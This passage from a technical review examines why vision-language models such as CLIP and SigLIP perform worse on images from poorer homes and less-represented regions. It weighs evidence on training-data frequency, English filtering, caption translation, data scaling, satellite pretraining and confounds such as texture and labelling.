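| LAION-400M, ViT-B-32 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Accuracy rises only approximately linearly with the logarithm of pre-training frequency. For ViT-B-32, successive tenfold increases in frequency add about 4, 5 and 9 points of accuracy. In the two smallest datasets, accuracy dips for some of the most frequent concepts, which Udandarao and colleagues attribute partly to words with several meanings, such as "bear" and "watch".

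Models trained on LAION-400M also did surprisingly well on concepts with a count of zero. The count probably misses many examples, because the team set the image tagger to avoid false matches even if it missed some real ones. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model never trained on pictures of a concept.

These figures are averages over many concepts, and individual concepts can lie far from the line. Even if the relation holds for places, it would predict the average accuracy for a hundred rare cities much better than the accuracy for a single city such as Nnewi.

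### Checks on other explanations

Frequent concepts also tend to have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, so these near-copies could explain the higher accuracy, rather than the number of examples. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to test images from a 200-million-pair version of LAION and studied a CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million. Its accuracy fell a great deal overall, but still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

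In a second check, the relation between frequency and accuracy also appeared in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million artificial images with artificial captions. On the web, people choose what to photograph, so common subjects may also be distinctive or easy to photograph. SynthCI-30M has a deliberately different mix of concepts, and its images don't come from photographers. The result supports a real effect of frequency, although common concepts could still be easier to recognise in an artificial collection.

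The relation also held when the team counted only captions or only images, when they reworded the class names, and when they tested two variants of CLIP with different training methods.

The checks don't fully account for how difficult the concepts themselves are. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Many of the concepts are specific bird species or aircraft models. A Cassin's finch is rare in captions, but it also looks much like other finches. Small towns are likewise both rare in the data and similar to one another. The gap was smaller for more capable models, so greater overall ability seems to partly compensate for rarity.

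A smaller experiment is closer to the case of cities because it used the names of individuals. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced portraits of 360 public figures, and six people judged whether each portrait matched a real photograph. The scores again rose with the logarithm of the name's frequency in the captions.

### What a hundredfold difference would mean for two cities

Suppose city A has 5,000 examples in LAION-400M and city B has 50, and ViT-B-32 learns cities the way it learns other concepts. The table gives 65.0% accuracy for concepts in A's frequency range and 50.5% for those in B's. The expected gap is therefore 14.5 points for a hundredfold difference in frequency, or about 7.2 points per tenfold difference.

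New examples would help B far more than A. Adding 450 pictures of B would raise its count to 500 and its expected accuracy by about 7 points. The same number of new pictures of A would add only $7.2 \times \log_{10}(5{,}450/5{,}000) \approx 0.3$ points. Raising A's expected accuracy by about 7 points would take 45,000 new pictures. B would need 4,950 new pictures in total to catch up with A.

The gap would depend on the model and the dataset. For the ResNet-50 trained on CC-3M, the same hundredfold difference corresponds to 24 points. The assumption that cities behave like other concepts is also untested here. Udandarao and colleagues used 17 classification tests, including Country211, in which the model must identify the country where a photograph was taken, but their main results are averages over all 17. The counting method is also doubtful for countries, because the image tagger would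 have to recognize a country such as Botswana from a picture alone.

A rough comparison with CLIP's results on GeoDE gives mixed support. Europe has about eight times as many English captions as Africa in Re-LAION. At 7.2 points per tenfold increase, the expected accuracy gap is 6.6 points, and CLIP's gap between European and African objects was 7.1. But the calculation fails for GeoDE's images from the Americas, mainly Latin America. South America has even fewer captions than Africa, yet CLIP was nearly as accurate on these images as on European ones. The close match for Africa may therefore be a coincidence, especially since CLIP was trained on a different, undisclosed dataset.

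### Naming the country of a photograph

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested generative models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on Country211, which contains 100 Flickr photographs from each of 211 countries and territories. Because the numbers are equal, over-prediction is easy to spot. The models named the country either freely or from a list. The wrong options on the list were either four random countries or neighbouring or culturally similar ones. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for some of the regions.

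| Region | Free answer | Random options | Similar options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 83.8 | 71.6 |
| North America | 41.9 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 77.5 | 57.9 |
| South America | 20.4 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 68.2 | 57.0 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 68.0 | 69.7 |

All the models over-predicted the United States, India and Brazil. They often labelled photographs from Africa and rural South America as India. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that these three countries are over-represented in the training data or have more distinctive features. They did not measure either hypothesis, although their conclusion presents over-representation as a finding.

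Counts from public datasets support the frequency explanation for the United States, but much less for Brazil. South America rarely appears in English captions, and OLMo-2's training text mentions Brazil far less often than France. The United Kingdom ranks second in the English captions, yet it isn't among the three countries that every model over-predicted. The models may have trained on far more Portuguese and Hindi material than these datasets contain. Or India and Brazil may be reasonable guesses for an unfamiliar warm place because so many people live there.

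South Asia's score is probably inflated because the model answers "India" too often. Western Europe has plenty of captions, but its score may be low because its many small, neighbouring countries have similar streets and are hard to tell apart.

The multiple-choice results help indicate whether models lack knowledge or favour common countries. South Asia and Central America were 38 points apart with free answers but 17.5 points apart with random options, so the models evidently knew more about Central America than their free answers showed. Part of the drop is an effect of scale, since guessing among five options is right 20% of the time. If guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100, South Asia scores 82 and Central America 60. This 22-point gap remains even though India is rarely among the wrong options, which suggests that the models also know less about Central America.

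When the answer options were similar countries, accuracy was about the same for Central America and South Asia. But the difficulty of this version depends on which neighbours a country has, so it is a poor basis for comparing regions.

### Famous buildings and their dates

Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for pre-training frequency. Their dataset, YearGuessr, has 55,546 photographs of buildings in 157 countries, and the task is to estimate when each building was constructed. An estimate counts as correct if it is within five years. They compared buildings whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a year with those whose pages had more than 100,000.

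| Model | Under 100 views | Over 100,000 views | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 58.4 | +34.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0 | 48.7 | +29.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.8 | 43.4 | +16.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.5 | 32.7 | +14.3 |
| CLIP | 13.5 | 8.0 | −5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B (image-only) | 16.6 | 12.7 | −3.9 |

The largest difference, which the abstract describes as "up to 34% higher accuracy", is 34 percentage points, and Gemini's accuracy more than doubled. The reported percentages imply that only 113 test buildings had over 100,000 views, so the difference is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but it is still far too large to be due to chance.

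The results for the last two models show that famous buildings are not inherently easier to date. ConvNeXt-B, which was trained on YearGuessr photographs and had to rely on appearance, did slightly worse on famous buildings. Szu-Tu and colleagues suggest that renovations and mixed styles make these buildings harder to date. The chatbots probably recognised famous buildings and recalled their dates, which they could not do for unfamiliar ones.

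CLIP is an exception. It probably trained on many pictures of famous buildings, but this did not help it estimate when they were built. Captions often name a building but seldom give its construction year, so many pictures of something help only if their captions contain the information the task requires. For the same reason, a thousand captions containing "Lagos" may improve geolocation there without helping a model name a stove in a Lagos kitchen.

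The figures by continent are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by an average of 24 years in the Americas, 63 in Africa and 58 in Europe. Szu-Tu and colleagues link such differences to skewed pre-training data, but Europe has far more captions than Africa and nearly the same error. Europe's result is more likely due to the age of its buildings. The model's average error was 274 years for buildings from 1000 to 1150 and about 20 years for those built since 1900. A fair comparison of continents would need buildings of similar age.

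### Generated pictures of cultural objects

Image generators can also show what a model has learned about a place. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied generated pictures of 300 cultural items from 64 countries and asked three people from each country to rate the pictures of items from their own culture. One of the items was banku, a kind of dumpling from Ghana. Given only the name, a generator drew a bank. When the prompt also mentioned Ghana, it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt described banku as a type of dumpling, and the result looked like a generic dumpling rather than a Ghanaian one.

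Rege and colleagues place items like banku in the "long tail" of rare things in the training data, but they infer this from the generator's behaviour rather than from caption counts. They compare pictures generated from an item's name with pictures generated from its category. The similarity was 0.83 for pierogi and 0.49 for banku, which they take as a sign that the generator represents pierogi well and banku poorly. This can help find weak spots, but it can't show that rarity causes them, because the poor pictures are themselves the evidence of rarity.

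The measure is also only weakly related to quality. Its correlation with people's ratings of how closely the pictures resembled real photographs ranged from 0.12 to 0.38, depending on the generator and the model used to measure similarity.

Comparing generators gives better evidence of how much the amount of data matters. Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on far more data than version 1.5, yet raters gave it only 2.99 out of 5 for how likely its pictures were to be found in their country, up from 2.72 for the older version. The two differ in other ways too, but a much larger training set evidently did not solve the problem.

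### Wealth, tourism and fame

None of these studies compares accuracy for individual cities or countries with the number of captions about them in the model's own training data. Researchers could test this relationship directly on a model whose training data is public. They could count captions by country with the method of Basu and colleagues, test the model on the same number of comparable photographs from each country, and check whether accuracy rises with the logarithm of the count.

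Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the places with the most captions differ from others in many ways. Rich countries produce more pictures, and their homes contain more objects that look like typical examples of their labels. Tourists photograph recognisable sights, which adds captions and can also make the test photographs easier, since many test sets come from Flickr. A place can also have many pictures because it is easy to recognise, rather than the other way round. Venice looks like almost nowhere else, so people photograph it often, but a model might need only a few dozen of those pictures to recognise it.

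Researchers can try to separate these influences by including GDP, visitor numbers and population in the same analysis, but the world has only about 200 countries. The correlation between a country's captions and its GDP is 0.82 on average in the datasets that Basu and colleagues studied. If it is just as high in the direct test, including GDP multiplies the uncertainty about the effect of captions by

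$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.82^2}} \approx 1.75$$

Making up for this would take about three times as many countries. Using a proxy for frequency makes the problem worse. If GDP stands in for the number of captions, the analysis cannot distinguish the effect of captions from that of wealth.

Comparing cities within one country removes some of these differences, because the cities share a national economy, a language and often a style of road sign, but they still differ in size, fame and appearance. A more convincing approach is to train the same model on different selections of data and test each version on the same photographs.

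## What happens when the training data is changed

When researchers train the same model on different data and keep the amount of training the same, any difference in accuracy must come from the data or from chance. These experiments are the closest thing to causal evidence about accuracy gaps. However, the ones on captioned photographs changed the language, selection or amount of data, not the number of captions about a particular place, so they are only indirect evidence about pre-training frequency.

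### Removing the English filter

Many developers train contrastive models only on images with English captions. To measure the effect of this filter, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of image-text pairs from the web. The first version had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the second version's images with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs. The team trained three models on each version, with different random starting points, to see how much the results varied by chance.

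The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The landmark test is the one with 884 possible names. MaRVL contains pictures that native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose to illustrate concepts from their cultures. COCO tests whether a model can match everyday photographs, mostly from Western countries, with their captions.

| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
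|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

Every difference between the first and last columns is statistically significant. The largest gain was on landmarks, where the translated data led to about 87 more correct answers on 1,542 photographs. A model with worldwide training data named the Milad Tower, which the English-only model had called the CN Tower. The gains on household objects were much smaller, at 1.4 points on Dollar Street and 1.0 on GeoDE. A model can often recognise a foreign chair because it looks like familiar ones, but it can hardly learn a tower's name without captions that mention it.

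For household objects, most of the gain appeared only after translation. The tests use English class names, and a model trained on images of Iranian stoves with only Persian captions may not associate them with the word "stove".

Pouget and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could identify the country in an image using only the image encoder's output, after training on up to 25 example images per country. On GeoDE, accuracy was 23.2% with English-only training data, 37.1% with worldwide data and 36.5% with the translated version of the worldwide data. On Dollar Street, it was 24.4%, 30.1% and 29.2%. Translation didn't help here, presumably because the test involves no text.

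The English filter therefore hurt geolocation far more than recognition. This is partly because the models already named 92% of GeoDE's objects correctly and had little room to improve. But the gap also appeared on Dollar Street, where they had plenty of room to improve. There, the same change in data added 4.8 points to geolocation and only 1.4 to recognition.

Some seemingly international tests do not detect the effect. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 images for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. When the captions were in English, the three kinds of model did not differ significantly. Pouget and colleagues suspect that tourists took most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

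### The trade-off with ImageNet and COCO

Removing the English filter and translating the captions lowered scores by 2.1 points on ImageNet and about 5 on COCO, so a developer who judged the data by these two benchmarks would keep the filter. Pouget and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by combining the English and translated worldwide data. The table shows three of their combinations.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
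|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Mixture, five parts English to one part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Worldwide first, English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English first, worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |

The first two combinations gained 2 to 3 points on landmarks and lost almost nothing on ImageNet. That was less than half the gain from worldwide data alone, so the trade-off still exists, though it is milder than it first appears. The order of training also matters. Starting with English data and adding worldwide data at the end improved landmark recognition by a similar amount but lost nearly 2 points on ImageNet.

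### Translating captions before filtering

A dataset can end up mostly English even if nobody filters it by language. Many developers use a model such as CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption, and keep only the best matches. A model trained mainly on English captions gives low scores to captions in languages it processes poorly.

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, tested a remedy on 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, about a third of which had English captions. They translated all the captions into English before scoring them, then kept the top 20% by score. Translation raised the number of pairs with originally non-English captions from 10.7 million to 14.6 million of the 25.6 million kept. They then trained a small CLIP model on each selection for the same number of steps. The GeoDE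 column gives accuracy for the region where the model did worst, which they identify as Africa for their best model.

| Training data | GeoDE, worst region | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Original captions, filtered | 68.8 | 31.6 |
| Original captions, filtered and then translated | 66.8 | 30.4 |
| Translated captions, filtered | 70.9 | 32.9 |
| Second and fourth selections together | 72.5 | 33.6 |

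Translating captions after filtering lowered accuracy. The benefit of translating before filtering therefore came from selecting different pairs, not from having all the text in English. The two selections of 25.6 million pairs shared only about two-thirds of their images.

To see how much the new captions contributed, Nguyen and colleagues kept the images from the fourth row and replaced their captions with machine-written descriptions. Accuracy on the worst region fell from 70.9% to 69.6%, still above the 68.8% for the original captions. The new images alone may therefore account for part of the gain. This is weak evidence, because the captioning model was trained on little multilingual data and may describe unfamiliar scenes badly.

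Translated worldwide data also improved ImageNet accuracy in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, unlike in those by Pouget and colleagues. The difference may be due to how much English data each group started with. Pouget and colleagues compared their worldwide data with an English set drawn from a huge collection, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had at most 20 million English pairs after moderate filtering. Adding pairs from other languages helps more when good English pairs are scarce, even on a Western test.

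It isn't clear why Africa benefited. African languages make up only a small part of the selected captions, and translation let through more captions from European languages than from African ones. Some of the French, Portuguese or Spanish captions may describe African scenes, or pictures from other parts of the world may resemble African homes more than pictures with English captions do. Nguyen and colleagues counted languages rather than places, so their data can't show whether either explanation is right.

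### A hundred billion pairs

Another option is to collect more data of every kind. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, built a Google dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages, with no language or quality filter. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it, so the mix of places stayed roughly the same. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on the full dataset and on each sample.

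Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model trained on the 10-billion set saw every pair ten times. Because the amount of training was the same, the experiment tests the effect of more varied examples.

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs improved geolocation most. With ten example images per country, the largest model's geolocation accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.2% on landmark recognition, from 51.4% to 52.7% on recognition of Dollar Street objects, and by 0.7 points on ImageNet. Across the models, the improvement was statistically significant on the tests of cultural diversity but not on the Western-oriented tests.

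If these models behaved like the one trained on LAION-400M, the log-linear relation between frequency and accuracy would predict a gain of about 7 points for ten times as many examples. The gain on Dollar Street objects may have been smaller because the number of different pictures of stoves or toothbrushes increased, but the number of times a model saw these objects didn't. The models may also have been close to the limit of what they could learn about common objects.

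### Quality filters and rare languages

Wang and colleagues also tested quality filtering separately from language. They used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs whose image and text matched well, and compared these with 5 billion random English pairs. The CLIP filter improved results on Western-oriented tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity and could widen the gaps between groups. A filter they trained on unfiltered multilingual data had the same drawback, so the CLIP filter's English training isn't the only cause.

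One reason may be that CLIP gives lower match scores to pictures from poor homes and their labels, as its results on Dollar Street showed. A filter with a fixed cut-off would therefore discard more of these pictures, even if their captions were accurate. A model trained on the remaining pictures could then be even more biased toward rich homes, and a developer might use that model as the next filter.

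A developer can also give more weight to languages that are rare in the training data. Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8% of the 100 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues repeated pairs in these languages until each made up 1% of the training examples, which increased Swahili's share more than twentyfold. Results improved for these languages and on tests of cultural diversity, but worsened slightly for common languages.

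They describe the result as consistent with MetaCLIP 2 (2025), Meta's method for training contrastive models on data from around the world. A limited search found no figures by region for MetaCLIP 2, so it can't yet show whether selecting training data worldwide narrows geographic gaps.

### Satellite images from one continent

Researchers who work with satellite images can control geography more directly, because they know the coordinates of every picture. Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, built seven training sets of 700,000 images each. Six of the sets each came from a different continent, and the seventh had equal shares from all six. They trained a copy of SatMAE on each set. SatMAE is a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of satellite images. They then froze each copy and trained a simple layer on top of it for each test, usually with fewer than 5,000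 labelled images.

The table shows results on two tests with equal numbers of images from each continent. In one, the model classifies scenes such as solar farms and swimming pools. In the other, it estimates population density, and its estimates are scored with $R^2$.

| Training images | Scene accuracy (%) | Population, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33 | 0.23 |
| North America | 32 | 0.22 |
| South America | 27 | 0.20 |
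| Asia | 27 | 0.20 |
| All six continents | 23 | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 23 | 0.14 |
| Africa | 15 | 0.08 |
| No pre-training | 12 | 0.03 |

Training on European images gave better results than training on the balanced set, and the training sets ranked in much the same order when Kaur and colleagues tested scene classification on each continent separately. North America was the only continent where training on local images gave better results than training on European ones. All the models, including the one trained on European images, were most accurate on the African test scenes and least accurate on the European ones. The scene types differed between continents, so this doesn't mean that the models handle African images best.

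To explain the ranking, Kaur and colleagues measured how varied the pixel values are within each image. They sorted the values in each spectral band (a range of visible or infrared light) into 100 bins and computed the entropy, which is high when the pixels spread evenly across the bins. The average entropy over all bands and images was 2.46 for Europe and 1.61 for Africa. The images came from random points on land, so many of the African ones probably show desert, and a model learns little from filling in a hidden patch of sand.

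Across ten training sets (these seven and three published ones), the correlation with performance was 0.84 for this spectral diversity, 0.42 for diversity of continents, 0.43 for ecological zones and 0.30 for types of land cover. Ten sets are too few to rank these measures firmly. The 95% intervals for spectral diversity (roughly 0.45 to 0.96) and diversity of continents (roughly −0.3 to 0.8) overlap.

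In an earlier experiment by four of the same researchers, global coverage usually gave better results. Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?*, compared three globally balanced ways of choosing pre-training locations with two narrow ones, which used only natural forests or only areas around large cities. For example, when one model identified ecological zones from coordinates, its F1 score for Africa was 0.78 with random locations, 0.72 with cities and 0.59 with forests. The forest score was lower than the score without pre-training.

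For a second model, which had to tell cropland from other land, city data instead worked as well as balanced data. The differences between the selections shrank for both models as Purohit and colleagues provided more labelled examples for the final task. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Purohit and colleagues never trained a model on a single continent. Europe contains farms, towns, forests and coasts, so data from it is much more varied than data from forests alone.

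These findings carry over only partly to captioned photographs. SatMAE learns general visual patterns during pre-training, then learns names from the labelled examples for each test. A zero-shot model has to learn the names during pre-training, and European pictures, however varied, will not teach it what the Milad Tower is called or which streets are in Nnewi. Local data should therefore matter much more for geolocation and landmarks than for satellite scenes.

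The satellite results are more relevant to recognising everyday objects. They suggest that adding pictures from a neglected region may do little good if the pictures are too similar to one another. For example, adding a million African images from safari websites would probably not make a model much better at recognising African kitchens.

### Changes after pre-training

Developers and users can also try to reduce gaps without changing the pre-training data. Richards and colleagues reduced them by retraining a classifier's last layer on Dollar Street. Changing the text that a contrastive model compares with the images takes even less computation. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, repeated the search test on Dollar Street with a multilingual model. They added a country or a phrase such as "from a poor country" to prompts such as "This is a photo of cutlery".

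The table gives recall for images from the poorest and richest quarters of homes. The first row is calculated from the changes that Nwatu and colleagues report for the second row.

| Prompt | Poorest homes | Richest homes |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 21.5 | 44.4 |
| Object and the name of a poor country | 31.2 | 21.9 |

Naming a poor country in the prompt helped the search find more images from poor homes but halved recall for images from rich ones. Adding "poor country" or a similar phrase had a weaker effect in the same direction. Part of the trade-off comes from the test, which returns a fixed number of images, so those from poor homes can displace others. The prompts are useful for finding pit latrines for a more varied dataset. They are less useful for recognising an object in an unknown home, because the user would have to supply the country or income first.

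The improvement shows that the model had learned something about how objects look in poor homes but didn't use it when the prompt named only the object. But in 35 of 39 countries, a prompt translated into a major local language retrieved fewer images from that country's poorer homes than the English prompt did.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and learns to favour the better ones, is another option for generative models. *Urban-R1* (2025) applies it to geographic bias in tasks such as estimating a region's GDP. The method compares several lines of reasoning within the same geographic group and favours those based on evidence that holds across places. This may teach a model to rely less on regional stereotypes, but that is a different problem from naming an object or a city.

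### Which data changes narrowed the gaps

In theory, changing the mix of training data should narrow accuracy gaps between places more than changing its amount. Under the log-linear relation, the expected gap between two places depends only on the ratio of their numbers of examples. Ten times as much data about both places would raise accuracy for both but leave the gap unchanged, while adding data only about the place with fewer examples would narrow it.

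The experiments gave broadly consistent results. The table shows the percentage-point gaps in recognition accuracy between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street and between Europe and Africa in GeoDE.

| Change in training data | Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only to worldwide, translated | Dollar Street | 32.5 | 27.4 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, small model | Dollar Street | 29.9 | 29.0 |
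| 10 to 100 billion pairs, medium model | Dollar Street | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, large model | Dollar Street | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, small model | GeoDE | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, medium model | GeoDE | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, large model | GeoDE | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Removing the English filter and translating the captions narrowed the accuracy gap between income groups by 5.1 points, but the gap is still very large. Geographic differences on Dollar Street also shrank, as accuracy rose for regions such as Africa and South America and fell for North America and Europe.

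Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling to 100 billion pairs reduces disparities, but their figures support this only for GeoDE. The income gap barely changed, and it grew for the medium model. On GeoDE, the medium model improved most clearly, with accuracy rising by 1.7 points for Africa and 0.4 for Europe. The small model's gap shrank mainly because its accuracy on Europe fell. That model also had a smaller gap with 1 billion pairs (4.7 points) than with 10 billion, so changes of about a point may be due to chance.

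Translating captions before filtering mostly raised accuracy in all regions together. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the top 30% of pairs, translation raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa, from 66.3% to 71.8%. Europe had the second-largest gain, which must have been at least about 3.9 points to produce that average, so the gap between Africa and Europe narrowed by at most about 1.6 points.

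The gain for the worst region also depends on how strict the filter is. Keeping the top 20% of pairs gave the best overall results, but the worst region gained only 2.1 points. After ten times as much training, the gain was 2.9 points with the top 30% and 0.3 points with the top 20%.

Worldwide data doesn't help every neglected place. On MaRVL, the translated data that Pouget and colleagues used improved accuracy on pictures chosen by speakers of Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese, but made little difference on those chosen by speakers of Tamil and Swahili. Swahili makes up 0.046% of the pairs in Google's 100-billion set, so removing an English filter adds very few Swahili captions.

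## Causes other than frequency

A rough check in *OpenStreetView-5M* (2024) suggests that causes other than frequency could explain much of the geographic variation in accuracy. Astruc, Dufour and colleagues trained a geolocation network on 4.9 million street photographs and compared its errors with the density of training images across the globe. Errors were larger where images were sparse, as in South America, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means density would account for about 6% of the variation in error in a straight-line model. That figure probably understates the role of frequency, because accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of examples, and because the network's image encoder had already learned from web captions, which the density figures leave out.

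### Objects that look different or are harder to see

A model may fail on a stove in a poor home because the stove looks unlike most stoves, or because the picture is dark or something blocks the view. If so, errors should vary from picture to picture within a region, and the model should fail most often on unusual or badly lit pictures.

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Laura Gustafson and colleagues at Meta tested this on Dollar Street. For each class of object they chose three reference pictures, usually the ones that a standard classifier recognised with most confidence. Annotators compared each of the 14,000 images with the reference pictures for its class and marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour or lighting, set it apart. Most factors were about equally common at all incomes, but texture was the clear exception.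 Annotators marked it for 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes, and for 7.8% of African images and 2% of European ones.

To link the factors to mistakes, Gustafson and colleagues computed an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 0 means that a factor is as common among the misclassified images as among all images, and +1 means that it is twice as common. These are the factors with the highest ratios for a CLIP model:

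| Images | Factors most associated with errors |
|---|---|
| Low income | Texture (+1.7), blocked view (+1.2), darker lighting (+0.9) |
| High income | Smaller object (+2.8) |
| Africa | Texture (+1.6), blocked view (+0.9), darker lighting (+0.8) |
| Europe | Smaller object (+2.8), several objects (+0.7) |
| The Americas | Smaller object (+1.2), several objects (+0.3) |

The results for low incomes and for Africa are similar partly because more than half of Dollar Street's low-income images come from Africa.

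Texture explains only a small part of the errors. A ratio of +1.7 means texture is 2.7 times as common among errors, so at most about 28% of CLIP's errors on low-income homes involve an image marked for texture. If those images were no harder than the rest, CLIP would make roughly a fifth fewer errors there.

The method is also somewhat circular. The reference pictures are easy for a classifier, so annotators were in effect marking how each image differs from an easy picture. This made some link between the factors and errors likely from the start, so the ranking of the factors is more informative than the link itself.

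A small experiment suggests that texture causes some of the errors. Gustafson and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on ImageNet, one of them with a method that reduces reliance on texture. On low-income images marked for texture, the method raised the share with a correct label among the top five from 25.2% to 29.3%. On African images marked for texture, the share rose from 18.6% to 21.6%. The training data included no new pictures of poor homes, so frequency can't be the only cause. But only a tenth of low-income images are marked for texture, so the 4-point gain adds only 0.4 points to accuracy on low-income homes overall.

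Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. The number of training images per class correlated weakly with accuracy, between 0.10 and 0.22 for five models, and Gustafson and colleagues conclude that class imbalance explains very little. Frequency by place could still matter, because a count of stove pictures covers stoves everywhere. The training data could include thousands of stove pictures and none from Burkina Faso.

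How people take the pictures probably matters too. GeoDE's strict instructions to photographers may be one reason its regional gaps are smaller than Dollar Street's, though another is that GeoDE lacks the poorest homes.

*GeoAgent* compared the quality of Street View images from developing and developed countries. Those from developing countries were slightly newer (a median age of 2.5 years against 3.1) and about equally sharp, but the models' average geolocation error was still larger in developing countries.

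### Labels that fit some homes better than others

Some errors may come from the answer key, since Dollar Street often labels objects by their use. Accepting other reasonable names would remove these errors without changing the model or its training data.

Richards and colleagues used several ImageNet pairings that suit richer homes. "Toilet" is paired with "toilet seat", which a pit latrine may not have. Soap for hands and body is paired with "soap dispenser", and "source of cool" with "electric fan". However, the pairing of cutlery with "wooden spoon" may well favour poorer homes.

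Language also affects which pictures get into the training data. DeVries and colleagues point out that dataset builders usually start from a list of English words and search for pictures tagged with them, which misses objects that have no English name. Searching in English also skews the pictures of other objects, since Flickr searches for the same noun in English and Hindi returned visibly different pictures. The people who judged the models' answers in that study all lived in the United States, but after looking at examples, DeVries and colleagues thought this had little effect.

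People name familiar things more precisely. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), all the Dutch annotators recognised a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. The English-speaking annotators described it as a yellow truck or a strange wooden trailer. If web captions have the same problem, a training set could contain many pictures of street organs but few captions that name them. A count of the pictures would then overstate what a model could learn from them, and adding more pictures with equally vague captions wouldn't help.

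Gustafson and colleagues checked whether Dollar Street's labels make sense to locals but not to outsiders. Their first annotators had disputed the labels of 2,476 images, or 18.1% of those they saw. A second group, from several continents, then judged the disputed labels. Annotators from the region where a picture was taken were no more willing to accept its label than annotators from elsewhere. The locals rejected 49.1% of the disputed labels, and the others rejected 46.8%.

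The labels are still a problem, since these figures imply that a second annotator would reject the labels on about 9% of the images. Among the disputed images, the rejection rate was 88% for toilet paper and 84% for refrigerators, two classes that Dollar Street often labels by use. However, the check compared groups of annotators, not groups of homes, so it can't show how much of the income gap comes from labels. Rescoring the models without the disputed images would be a simple way to estimate that.

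### Places that look alike

Some places may be hard to identify because they resemble others. If so, models should mistake look-alikes for each other, in both directions. A model that prefers common places instead makes errors in one direction, as when GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for other Nigerian cities.

*GeoAgent* found that models placed 23% of Thai locations in Vietnam and 18% of Vietnamese locations in Thailand, roughly the two-way confusion one would expect if the countries look alike. It also reports that the models' reasoning about Thailand contained no vocabulary specific to the country, but the paper's word lists for Thailand include "Bangkok" and "Thai script".

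Huang and colleagues report that models often answered Los Angeles for Australian photographs and Kyiv for Russian ones. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four models on these images, made far fewer of these mistakes, so at least some of these similar-looking places differ in ways that a better model can detect.

The clue that identifies a place in an image may not be part of the place itself. Astruc and colleagues mention that GeoGuessr players recognise Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of Google's camera car. A model could learn the same cue and score well on Street View images of Ghana, but fail on a tourist's photographs of Accra.

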